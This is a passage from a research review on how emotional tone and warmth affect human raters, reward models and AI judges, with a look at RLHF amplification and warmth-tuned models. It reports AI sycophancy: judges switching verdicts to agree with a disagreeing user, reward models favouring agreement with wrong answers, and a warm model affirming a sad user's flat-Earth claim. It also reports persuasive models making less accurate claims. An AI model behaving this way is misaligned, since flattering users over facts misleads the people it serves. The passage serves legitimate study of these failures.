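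Chen and Eger did not have anyone compare an argument directly with its own rewrite, because they wanted to limit the influence of people's opinions about whether emotion *ought* to be persuasive. This seems wise, since someone who sees the same argument twice, with the emotion removed from one copy, can fairly easily guess the purpose of the experiment.

The rewriting mostly worked. Readers found the heightened versions more emotional and the calmed versions less so. Crowdworkers rated a sample of 50 rewrites for similarity of content, where 5 meant identical content and 4 meant the same claims with small differences in detail. The average was 4.5, so some rewrites must have changed the substance a little.

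The ranking stayed the same in roughly 54% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the source of the arguments. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. On the debate portal, emotion helped and hurt about equally often, at around 18% of comparisons each. In the German collection, emotion hurt far more often than it helped (30% of comparisons against 14%), and Chen and Eger suggest that its topics often call for factual evidence.

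They conclude that emotion, when it matters, more often makes an argument convincing than weakens it. However, three of their five sets of arguments came from parliamentary debates. If the five sets are weighted equally, the figures above give emotion an advantage of only about 1.6 points. The average could easily have been negative with more arguments about health and fewer about refugees, so the contrast between political speeches and factual topics is more informative than the overall direction.

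Even the contrast may be partly an artefact of how the researchers counted changes.

| Judgement of the original pair | Change that counts as emotion helping | Change that counts as emotion hurting |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional argument more convincing | It later ties or loses | None possible |
| Tie | Emotional argument later loses | Emotional argument later wins |
| Neutral argument more convincing | None possible | Emotional argument later ties or wins |

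If readers prefer the emotional argument in 60% of the original pairs and the neutral one in 40%, then reverse one judgement in five at random, emotion will appear to help in 12% of comparisons and hurt in 8%, even though it had no effect. Readers of these arguments were not consistent with one another, since all five agreed on at most 16% of the judgements. Random changes of mind would produce the same pattern Chen and Eger found if members of parliament who spoke emotionally also tended to have the better arguments, and if the unemotional arguments in the German collection tended to be better. A control in which GPT-4o reworded an argument without changing its emotion would show how many of the changes are noise.

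The high share of unchanged rankings also needs caution. After the rewrite, a reader could find an argument only slightly more convincing than the other, instead of much more convincing, and the ranking would stay the same. The experiment does show that emotion rarely outweighs a clear difference in substance. The eleven language models that Chen and Eger tested on the same arguments behaved broadly as people did, though they often disagreed with people about particular pairs.

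### Information and emotion in AI persuasion

Chen and Eger asked people which argument they found convincing, whereas Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Almost 77,000 people in the UK took part, and the study covered 19 language models and more than 700 political issues. Participants gave their opinion on an issue, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and gave their opinion again.

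The researchers told the models to use different strategies. Concentrating on facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving opinions up to 27% more than a basic instruction to be persuasive. All the other strategies, including telling stories and framing the case in terms of the listener's moral values, were less effective. Models were also more persuasive when they made more factual claims in the conversation.

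This is evidence against the idea that AI systems persuade mainly by appealing to emotion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so it doesn't show that people respond to good information. People seem to have responded to how well informed the model appeared, which they could not easily check during a chat. The experiment also didn't isolate tone, since a model that tells stories chooses different material from one that lists statistics, and either could be warm or cold.

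In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and other researchers found that AI systems beat debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donation result could reflect emotional persuasion, since charity appeals often rely on sympathy, but AI and human persuaders differ in how much they know and how fast they can produce information, as well as in tone. Researchers would have to vary sympathy and information separately to find out what raised the money.

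### From jurors to raters

Jurors and raters both judge something they can't check directly. Van Doorn and colleagues describe a theory that emotion has little influence on blame when the evidence is strong and more when it is ambiguous. That fits the lens model's prediction for raters.

Jurors weigh evidence about someone else, while people rating a reply are often the ones it addresses. Gruesome photographs make jurors feel disgust at a crime and look for someone to blame. A warm reply makes readers feel better about themselves or their situation and gives them no one to blame. The photograph experiments are a reason to believe that feelings can affect judgements of unrelated matters, but these differences make them little help in estimating how much a kind sentence adds to a score.

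A paid annotator who reads a stranger's conversation is more like a juror, with nothing personal at stake and only the text to go on, while a user who rates an answer to their own question is more like the people who argued with Hackenburg's models. Van Doorn and colleagues worry that mock jurors don't feel the responsibility of deciding someone's fate. Annotators don't feel it either, so in this respect mock jurors may be more like annotators than like real jurors.

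Distress can make a complainant more credible, but it may well make a chatbot less so. People treat a complainant's distress as a sign that something really happened to her, but a chatbot's fear of failure isn't evidence of whether its answer on drug interactions is right. Expectations may also matter. Han and colleagues found with cheerful service chatbots that customers don't expect a machine to have emotions. If a calm complainant seems less credible because people expect her to be distressed, a frightened chatbot could seem less credible because people don't expect it to be frightened.

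Preference raters also don't deliberate, so they can't correct one another as jurors can. Developers pool the raters' separate choices, which averages out individual quirks but preserves any bias the raters share. Telling raters to ignore tone may not help, since similar instructions work poorly on mock jurors, but explaining why tone shouldn't count might make raters more willing to comply.

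## How reward models and AI judges score emotional tone

Once developers fit a reward model, its scores replace the raters' choices in training. The reward model may copy the raters' preference for warmth, exaggerate it or fail to capture it. For example, if raters choose the warm version of a reply 60% of the time, a reward model exaggerates their preference if it scores that version more than about 0.41 higher than the other.

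Researchers can collect far more scores from a reward model than from people, but it is harder to work out which features of a response affect those scores.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten public reward models by having each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and one built on Google's Gemma 2 scored 256,000. The researchers then looked up the tokens in two word lists from psychology. One list marks words as positive or negative, and the other rates them from −5 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

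Positive words scored higher, as they should when the question is about the greatest thing ever. In eight of the ten reward models, a line fitted to the positive words was steeper than one fitted to the negative words, meaning that the same difference in positivity changed the score more among positive words. Nine of the ten models showed this pattern when the question used "best" instead of "greatest".

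The researchers also asked for the worst thing ever. Negative words then scored higher, and the slope was steeper among them on average, though only five of the ten reward models showed this steeper slope. The reversal is good evidence against a general preference for cheerful words, because the scores depended on what the question called for. Christian and colleagues compare it to a finding that people give more weight to a holiday destination's attractions when deciding which trip to take, and more to its drawbacks when deciding which to cancel.

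They also suggest that reward models may be less sensitive to differences among bad responses because raters are usually asked which response is better, never which is worse. This is possible only if the wording changes which response raters prefer, since the Bradley-Terry model treats "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" as the same observation.

A test that scores one-word answers can't show how a reward model scores tone, because changing the word changes what the answer says. Answering "love" to a question about what is great makes a claim about love, which is different from giving another answer in a loving tone. Positive words also need not be warm. "Miraculous", for example, doesn't imply friendliness towards the reader. A word's score on its own also may not carry over to a paragraph that contains it.

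Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers, which gave slightly more evidence about warmth. They used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score from a small reward model built on Gemma. One of the highest-scoring answers it found to "What is the best thing ever?" was an ungrammatical tribute to authentic love that ended with "Cheers friend!" Another denied that there was a best thing, then congratulated the reader. Emojis were also common in the high-scoring answers.

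A friendly sign-off adds nothing to the answer, so its presence may be a sign that this reward model scores warmth favorably. But the search produces extreme cases, and the researchers don't report scores for the same strings without the friendly words. Deleting "Cheers friend!" and rescoring the rest would show how much the phrase contributed to the score.

When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the highest-scoring long answers avoided naming anything bad. The researchers think this could reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment, even where the question invites it. The highest-scoring answers to this question also scored lower than those to the positive one, but this difference means little because scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

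### Leanings inherited from the base model

The ten reward models varied considerably in which words they scored highest. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and the one built on Llama to "freedom".

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated where this difference came from. The researchers used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (achieving one's own goals) and communion (forming and keeping relationships), which are close to competence and warmth in the stereotype content model. They scored the words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for something good and half for something bad.

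On the positive prompts, reward models built on Gemma ranked communion words higher and agency words lower than reward models built on Llama did. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma reward model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. Llama reward models also favoured communion words in their top ten, but less strongly, with averages of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

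Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models, before any reward-model training. They measured how likely each model was to answer with each word. Communion words ranked higher in Gemma than in Llama, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the original versions trained only to predict text.

They also calculated the scores that would turn one language model into another through RLHF. This is possible for any two language models because RLHF, at its optimum, changes the odds of each response according to its score. Up to a constant, the score of a word is λ · log(q/p), where p is the word's probability in the starting model, q is its probability in the final model, and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

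Used directly, this formula gives huge scores to junk. If a string's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, log(q/p) is 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The junk string now scores about 0.000003, while a word whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 scores 0.21. By this measure, "Freedom" would gain the most in turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. "Love" ranked second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that the researchers tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

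Finally, they trained their own reward models from different base models, varying the source and amount of preference data but keeping the training settings the same. They report that the difference was repeatable and surprisingly durable.

Two developers could therefore use the same ratings and training method but end up with reward models that score warmth differently, because they started from different base models. If a reward model favours warm replies, the preference may have come from its raters or partly from its base model. This experiment has the same limit as the earlier one, however, because a reward model that ranks "love" highly as an answer might not give high scores to tax advice written in a loving tone.

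### A "guidance and support" feature

Another approach is to look inside a reward model for something that responds to warmth. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose score can be split into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a combination of features. There are tens of thousands of possible features, but only a small share are active for any given text. The researchers made the reward a weighted sum of these features:

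score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here z is how strongly a feature is active, w is its weight, and M is the number of features. The sparse autoencoder learned the features from ordinary text, and the researchers then fitted the weights to preference data. GPT-4o labeled each feature from examples of text that activated it.

| GPT-4o's label for the feature | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
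| General advice | +7.63 |
| Guidance and support | +3.60 |
| Numerical calculations and problem-solving | +3.51 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |

The examples for "guidance and support" include "Take care!" and an invitation to chat about other topics, so its positive weight suggests that friendly closings raise the score. But another example is a sentence about narrative technique in a well-crafted story, which has nothing to do with support. Similarly, the "derogatory and offensive" feature responds to advice on using aliases to keep a low profile, so its negative weight may lower the score for help with wrongdoing as well as for rudeness.

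Each feature contributes its weight multiplied by its activity to this reward model's score. The weight for insults is more than twice as large in magnitude as the weight for support, but the model penalises insults more than twice as heavily as it rewards support only if both features are equally active. A feature with a small weight can affect the score more than one with a large weight if it is much more active.

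When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature, scores rose for good answers to safety questions and stayed about the same for other responses. Multiplying the weight of the "guidance and support" feature, then scoring warm and neutral versions of the same replies, would show whether that feature tracks warmth.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

A more direct test is to change a reply's tone and see how the score changes. Language models can write the new versions cheaply, but they tend to change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to remove much of the resulting error.

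Comparing the average scores of existing positive and negative responses has the same weakness as the analyses of votes, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how many typos they contain. The comparison could show a large effect of sentiment even if the reward model ignored sentiment.

Having a language model rewrite each response with the opposite sentiment is an improvement, but the model can change other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, so the difference in scores between the original and the rewrite reflects both the change in sentiment and the corrections.

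Reber and colleagues instead rewrite each response twice, first to the opposite sentiment and then back again. They ignore the original's score and compare the two rewrites, both of which have had their typos corrected. Applied to warmth, the calculation for a reply y that starts out warm is:

effect = R(Re(Re(y, neutral), warm)) − R(Re(y, neutral))

Re(y, neutral) is the reply rewritten to be neutral, and R is the reward model's score. For a reply that starts out neutral, the procedure rewrites it to be warm, then rewrites the warm version to be neutral, and again subtracts the neutral rewrite's score from the warm rewrite's score.

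Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 to a reply's score for warmth and 0.3 for tidy text, and that the original replies are all untidy. If a warm original scores 2.0, an otherwise identical neutral one scores 1.6.

| | Starting from the warm reply | Starting from the neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the original | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Score after one rewrite, in the opposite tone | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Score after two rewrites, back in the original tone | 2.3 | 1.9 |
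| Effect of warmth, comparing original and first rewrite | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Effect of warmth, comparing the two rewrites | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With a single rewrite, warmth seems to have almost no effect when the original replies are warm, and nearly twice its true effect when they are neutral. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, these errors would cancel in the average. If 80% of the original replies were warm, the average would be 0.22, about half the true effect. The double rewrite gives the true effect, 0.4, in every case.

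To see whether such errors occur in practice, Reber and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses from Anthropic's preference data twice, first to change their sentiment and then to change it back. If the rewriting had changed only sentiment, the second rewrite would have restored the original distribution of scores. On a public reward model called ArmoRM, the distribution shifted noticeably, so the rewriting had also changed something else that affected ArmoRM's scores. The researchers report that, across their experiments, spurious associations strongly affected both the simple averages and the single-rewrite estimates.

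The same error could affect the comparisons between rewritten and original arguments in Chen and Eger's experiment, because GPT-4o may have made the rewritten arguments clearer as well as calmer or more emotional.

Rewriting twice doesn't remove every error. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is correct on average under two assumptions, but both could easily fail for warmth.

One assumption of the double rewrite is that GPT-4o makes the same accidental changes whichever way it shifts the tone. This holds for correcting typos, but probably not for softening criticism. When GPT-4o wrote friendly versions for Cheng and colleagues, it made one of the criticisms milder. If it did this every time it made a reply warm, and restored the harsher wording every time it made one neutral, only one of the two versions being compared would have the softer criticism. In the example above, if softer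 criticism raised the reward model's score by 0.2, the double rewrite would estimate the effect of warmth as 0.6.

The method also assumes that the accidental changes add the same amount to the score whatever the tone. Suppose warmth adds 0.4 to the score of an untidy reply but only 0.2 to that of a tidy one. Both rewrites are tidy, so the method gives 0.2, although warmth added 0.4 in the untidy originals.

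Removing warmth from warm replies can also have a different effect from adding it to neutral ones, and Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately. Averaging them would hide the difference if, for example, the warm replies mostly answered messages about grief and the neutral ones mostly answered questions about spreadsheets.

Changing sentiment can also change what a response claims. In one example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o made a film review positive by changing "without a doubt the worst movie" to "without a doubt the best movie", but the reviewer's rating of 2 did not change. Sentiment is most of a review's content, so a reward model could reasonably score the two versions very differently. To measure the effect of tone, researchers would need to start from replies whose facts and advice can stay fixed, and ask the rewriting model for warmth instead of positive sentiment.

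### Emotional answers and AI judges

Researchers can use similar rewrites to test AI judges, although a judge often compares two answers, while a reward model scores each one. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used six language models as judges and tested them for twelve possible biases, including one for sentiment. Much newer models have since replaced those judges, so the experiment is useful mainly for its design.

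The sentiment test used 500 questions in mathematics and science. For each question, a judge compared two answers and picked the better one. A language model then rewrote one of the answers in an emotional tone, with instructions to preserve its meaning and correctness, and the judge picked again. In an illustrative example, the rewrite adds "Regrettably" and a lament about the cruelty of reality to the false claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8.

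The result is a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the rewrite. A judge that ignored tone and was otherwise consistent would score 100%. Across the twelve biases, Ye and colleagues concluded that the more advanced models did well overall but still had significant biases in some tasks.

A robustness rate doesn't show whether emotion helped or hurt an answer. If 30 of the 500 verdicts change, the rate is 94% whichever way they move. The judge favours emotion if 25 of the 30 move towards the emotional answer, and penalises it if 25 move away. An even split, with 15 moving each way, could happen by chance.

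AI judges can change their verdicts after minor changes in how a case is presented. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), newer models decided legal disputes after reading arguments from both sides. Swapping the order of the two sides changed the outcome in 11% of trials for the most stable judges and 58% for the least stable. A judge that changed 6% of its verdicts after an emotional rewrite might change just as many after a rewrite that left the tone alone, so researchers need to measure both to tell whether tone had an effect.

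Mathematics questions may also make judges look less biased than they are. When one answer is right and the other wrong, a small preference for tone rarely changes the verdict. A bonus of 0.41 raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 60% when the answers are otherwise equal, but only from 88% to 92% when it already leads by 2. Tone should affect verdicts most when the answers are close in quality, as two replies from good chatbots often are.

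### Reason, emotion and credibility

Emotion also has little legitimate role in mathematics, whereas it may be part of what persuades people in an argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared the judgements of eight language models with those of users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The researchers paired 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with replies to the same posts that had not. Each model took the role of the original poster and judged whether the reply would change its view.

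The models agreed with the users only slightly more often than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5, and every model was wrong in more than 40% of its judgements.

Another language model, GPT-5.1, labelled each reply for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility (personal experience, expertise or a cited authority). Most replies used more than one kind of appeal. Half the replies in the data had earned a delta, so if a kind of appeal made no difference, replies using it would persuade people about 50% of the time.

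| Appeals in the reply | Share of replies | Persuaded the user | Persuaded the models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 1.0% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility only | 0.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Emotion and credibility | at most 1.5% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Reason, emotion and credibility | 15.2% | 57.1% | 65.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models give less weight to emotion than people do, and more to credibility. Purely emotional replies persuaded the models about half as often as replies that appealed only to reason (50.1%). But the figure for people is uncertain because it rests on only about 60 replies, or 1% of the data. If the replies are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 54%. The models' average lies below this range, but the gap could be anywhere from small to very large.

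The models didn't discount emotion when it came with other appeals. Replies with all three appeals persuaded the models more often than they persuaded people. This case is more relevant to rating AI responses, because a warm reply to a question usually contains information too. An AI judge might dismiss a reply that offers only sympathy but still give a high score to one that also includes facts and a citation.

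A feature of the wording that is closer to warmth is the use of "we" and "our", which can build rapport. Chen and colleagues counted how often each reply used these words. Replies that used them more were less likely to persuade the models (an odds ratio of 0.90), but their use had no reliable relation to whether people changed their minds. Confident wording was associated with slightly more success among people and no detectable difference among the models. Nobody rewrote the replies to vary only their wording, so those with more inclusive or confident wording could have differed in other ways too.

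The models' judgements also depended on the role they were given. When Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the user's reaction as outside observers, all eight predicted a change of mind less often than when playing the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly predicted a change of mind in 37.6% of cases when playing the user, but in only 8.6% as an observer. Purely emotional replies were the least persuasive kind in both roles. An AI judge may therefore give quite different scores when told to imagine being the user than when told to evaluate the exchange from outside.

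Whether an AI judge should weigh emotional arguments as people do depends on what the developer uses it for. Even where giving them little weight is desirable, it doesn't protect AI judges from emotional pressure. Researchers have reported that appeals to pity or flattery can inflate the scores these judges give.

### Legal content and rhetorical form

Suttle and Lillis tried to separate an argument's content from how well it is expressed. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so competent lawyers could defend either outcome. Four language models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Some of these models, along with others, then read the facts and the competing arguments and decided who should win.

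The researchers had two copies of an advocate model argue against each other to isolate the effect of legal content. They gave both copies the facts of the case, but gave only one a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. Both copies should write equally well, so any advantage for the copy with the summary ought to come from the content of its arguments.

The better-informed copy won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges. It won 56% to 68% of the time with GPT-4o as the advocate, and 51% to 59% with the stronger GPT-5.1. If content made no difference and the eight results were independent, all eight would favour the better-informed copy about 0.4% of the time. The results weren't fully independent, because the four judges decided the same cases, so the evidence is weaker than that, but it still indicates that content had some influence.

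Suttle and Lillis say they can't determine how much content matters compared with rhetorical form. A small advantage for the better-informed copy doesn't mean that rhetoric accounts for the rest, because the advocate models may have worked out most of the real lawyers' arguments from the facts alone, leaving little difference in content to measure.

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the argument in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive, and neither graduate did. The AI judges were apparently responding to something the graduates didn't consider important, which could have been style or a legal point the graduates missed.

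None of these comparisons varied emotional tone. The researchers classified the arguments by legal type, such as whether they relied on the text of a law or on precedent. A test of tone would keep the legal points fixed and rewrite the argument to be calm, indignant or sympathetic to the client.

In another experiment, Suttle and Lillis had each AI judge decide a case without hearing any arguments, then read an argument for the opposite result. The judge saw this argument either with no record of its earlier decision or as a user's reply to that decision. The four Claude set-ups changed their verdict far more often when the argument came from a user disagreeing with them, by 31 to 59 percentage points, while the two GPT-5.1 set-ups changed theirs slightly less often in that case. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy and point out that hearing two opposing sides largely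 removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with. By the same reasoning, an AI judge that compares two finished replies should be less prone to sycophancy than one that discusses its verdict with someone.

### Where models differ from people

A comparison with rankings from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher, offers evidence that reward models might exaggerate a human preference. The items come from Wikipedia and range from gravity to sliced bread. Christian and colleagues compared the site's ranking, built from 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 users, with the scores their ten reward models gave the same items as answers to what the greatest thing, person or concept ever is.

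The users ranked the universe first, while its average rank among the reward models was 320. "Technology" ranked around 48th for the users and 634th for the reward models. "Unconditional love" scored highest in five of the ten reward models, and "Compassion" scored highest in another. The researchers observe that most of the reward models' top items concern feelings.

The comparison isn't a fair test of whether the reward models exaggerate people's preference for warmth, although it looks as if they do. The website's users saw pictures, answered a differently worded question and weren't the people whose choices had trained the reward models. They also aren't a representative sample of any population. As before, the answer "Unconditional love" is about warmth but isn't warm in tone.

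In other respects the models resemble people. Longer replies and replies with links persuaded both language models and ChangeMyView users, and reward models respond to positive and negative questions in a way similar to a known human tendency. The clearest example of a human response that the models lack is that purely emotional arguments had little success with language models, though this finding is based on only about 60 replies.

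To test whether a reward model copies its raters' preference for warmth, researchers would need those raters to choose between warm and neutral replies, and the model to score the same pairs. They could then compare the raters' choices with the probabilities implied by the model's scores, much as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does for other attributes.

Using several models may not correct an error in how they score warmth, because models agree with one another more than they agree with people. On the EloEverything items, two reward models ordered a pair of items the same way about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the human ranking agreed about 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues also found that their eight language models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with the users.

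## What happened when models were made warmer

When training amplifies raters' preference for warmth, how much accuracy the model loses depends on whether warmth and accuracy conflict. One large experiment has directly tested whether they do. Two releases from April 2025 show what can happen when companies tune a chatbot to please its users, though neither isolates the effect of warmth.

### How selection enlarges a small preference

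The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is:

reward = quality + 0.3 × warmth

Quality and warmth are independent in this example, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Quality therefore counts more than three times as much as warmth.

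The reward has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.09), or about 1.04. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-reward response of 16 has an average reward of about 1.84. Responses with reward r have an average quality of r/1.09 and an average warmth of 0.3r/1.09. Choosing the highest-reward response therefore raises average quality by about 1.7 standard deviations and average warmth by about 0.5. About 70% of the chosen responses are warmer than the model's original average, up from 50% without selection.

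Quality still rises by 1.69 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 1.77 from choosing on quality alone. Choosing from more responses increases the gains in both quality and warmth. The best of 1,000 is 3.1 standard deviations better than average and 0.9 warmer.

Choosing the response with the highest reward increases warmth more when the responses are similar in quality. If quality varied only 0.3 times as much, it would affect the reward only as much as warmth does, and the highest-scoring of 16 responses would be 1.25 standard deviations warmer than average. If all 16 were equally good, the developer would be choosing the warmest.

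### When warmth and accuracy conflict

Suppose instead that warmer responses tend to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.5, and that raters can't check accuracy. "Quality" in the formula then covers only what raters can see, such as clear writing, which we can assume is unrelated to both warmth and accuracy. The best of 16 still gains 1.7 standard deviations of visible quality and 0.5 of warmth, but it loses 0.25 of accuracy, which the raters wouldn't notice.

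If raters catch some errors, the reward gains a term c × accuracy. Selection then raises accuracy if c is above 0.15 and lowers it if c is below 0.15, because the preference for warmth has a downward effect on accuracy of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Raters who like warmth can therefore still produce a more accurate model if they catch enough errors.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. If g measures some trait of a response, such as agreement with the user, best-of-N sampling changes its average by:

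N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the original model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to have higher values of U^(N−1). When N is 16, U^(N−1) is 0.46 for a response at the 95th percentile and only 0.00003 for one at the median, so the result depends on how common the trait is among the very highest-scoring responses. RLHF follows a similar rule at its optimum, with exp(r/λ) in place of U^(N−1).

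Light and heavy RLHF can push a trait in opposite directions. If most warm replies scored slightly below neutral ones but a few scored extremely high, a little RLHF would make the model colder and a lot would make it warmer. The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If it almost never produces the trait, or almost always does, its replies vary too little for training to change the trait much.

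Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward for agreement back to the raters' choices. When the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices exactly, the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average than correcting ones if the average log-odds of the agreeing response winning are positive. Agreeing responses can win more than half the time without meeting this condition. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. They win 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model gives correcting responses the higher average score. For the same reason, an overall win rate of 54% for warm replies wouldn't guarantee that RLHF makes a model warmer.

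The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and the reward models scored all 128. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling then made the model agree more on those prompts and less on the others.

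The theorems apply to any trait, including warmth, but the experiments measured only agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels more supportive, which would link it to warmth, but they don't test this. Raters could also favour agreement because they share the user's mistaken belief. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyses how shifts in the rater's own state can bias choices, whether or not a response agrees with the user.

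### Five models trained on warmer rewrites

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether making a model warmer makes it less accurate. They took 3,667 responses from 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewrites: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. This method, known as supervised fine-tuning, uses no preference ratings or reward model.

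The researchers measured warmth with GPT-2, a small, old language model. They compared the probability it assigned to a text after openings such as "My friend said" with the probability after openings such as "The stranger said". By this measure, the five models became much warmer during the first two passes through the training data and changed little after that. Human raters also found the trained models warmer. The researchers therefore compared each original model with its version after two passes.

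They tested both versions on four sets of questions with checkable answers.

| Test | What it covers | Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| MedQA | Medicine | 500 | 8.6 |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points in a regression that accounted for differences between models and tests. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the test, so this was a large relative increase, averaging 60% across the tests.

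The researchers then added a sentence to each question. In that sentence, the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the AI or said how much was at stake. In some versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer.

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.43 |
| Question with deference to the AI | 5.24 |
| Question with any emotion | 8.87 |
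| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a wrong answer suggested | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness seems to account for the whole effect of emotion. If the three emotions count equally towards the 8.87 average, anger and happiness must average about 7.4, the same as for the question alone. The researchers detected no difference from the plain question for either. In their example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

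The original models also made more mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer, but the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm the user's error. Each model answered the same questions with and without the suggestion, so the researchers could tell which answers changed to match the user and which the model would have got wrong anyway.

### The average and the abstract

According to the article's abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. That can't be the range of the average effects, since the highest average in the article is 12.1 points and the increases on all four tests are below 10. The preprint of the same study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gave the same range and the same 7.43-point average.

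Neither version explains how the researchers got the range. It probably describes the worse results among the 360 combinations of five models, four tests and 18 kinds of message. Some combinations could easily have had increases of 20 or 30 points while others had very small ones. A better summary is 7.43 points for a typical factual question, or about 11 or 12 when the user is sad or mistaken.

### Length, ability and cold style

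Training a model to adopt a style can also damage it in ways unrelated to that style, and Ibrahim and colleagues checked for several such effects. The warm models wrote shorter responses, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Shorter responses contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The warm and original models scored similarly on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and on a set of mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about equally often. The warm models therefore appear to have kept most of their knowledge, even though they were less likely to give the right answer in conversation.

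In the most informative control, the researchers had the same responses rewritten in a cold style and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower than those of the original models. The cold models were also consistently more accurate than the warm ones, with a statistically significant difference in 79% of conditions. The preprint, which had cold versions of only two models, reported around 90%. So training on rewritten conversations doesn't by itself make a model less accurate.

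However, the cold rewrites were also more direct and concise, and the warm ones combined empathy, informal language, words such as "we", and validation of the user. The experiment can't show which of these differences caused the errors. Validation is an obvious candidate because it is so close to agreement. If so, a model trained to be friendly without validating the user might lose much less accuracy. Training a separate model on each feature would test this.

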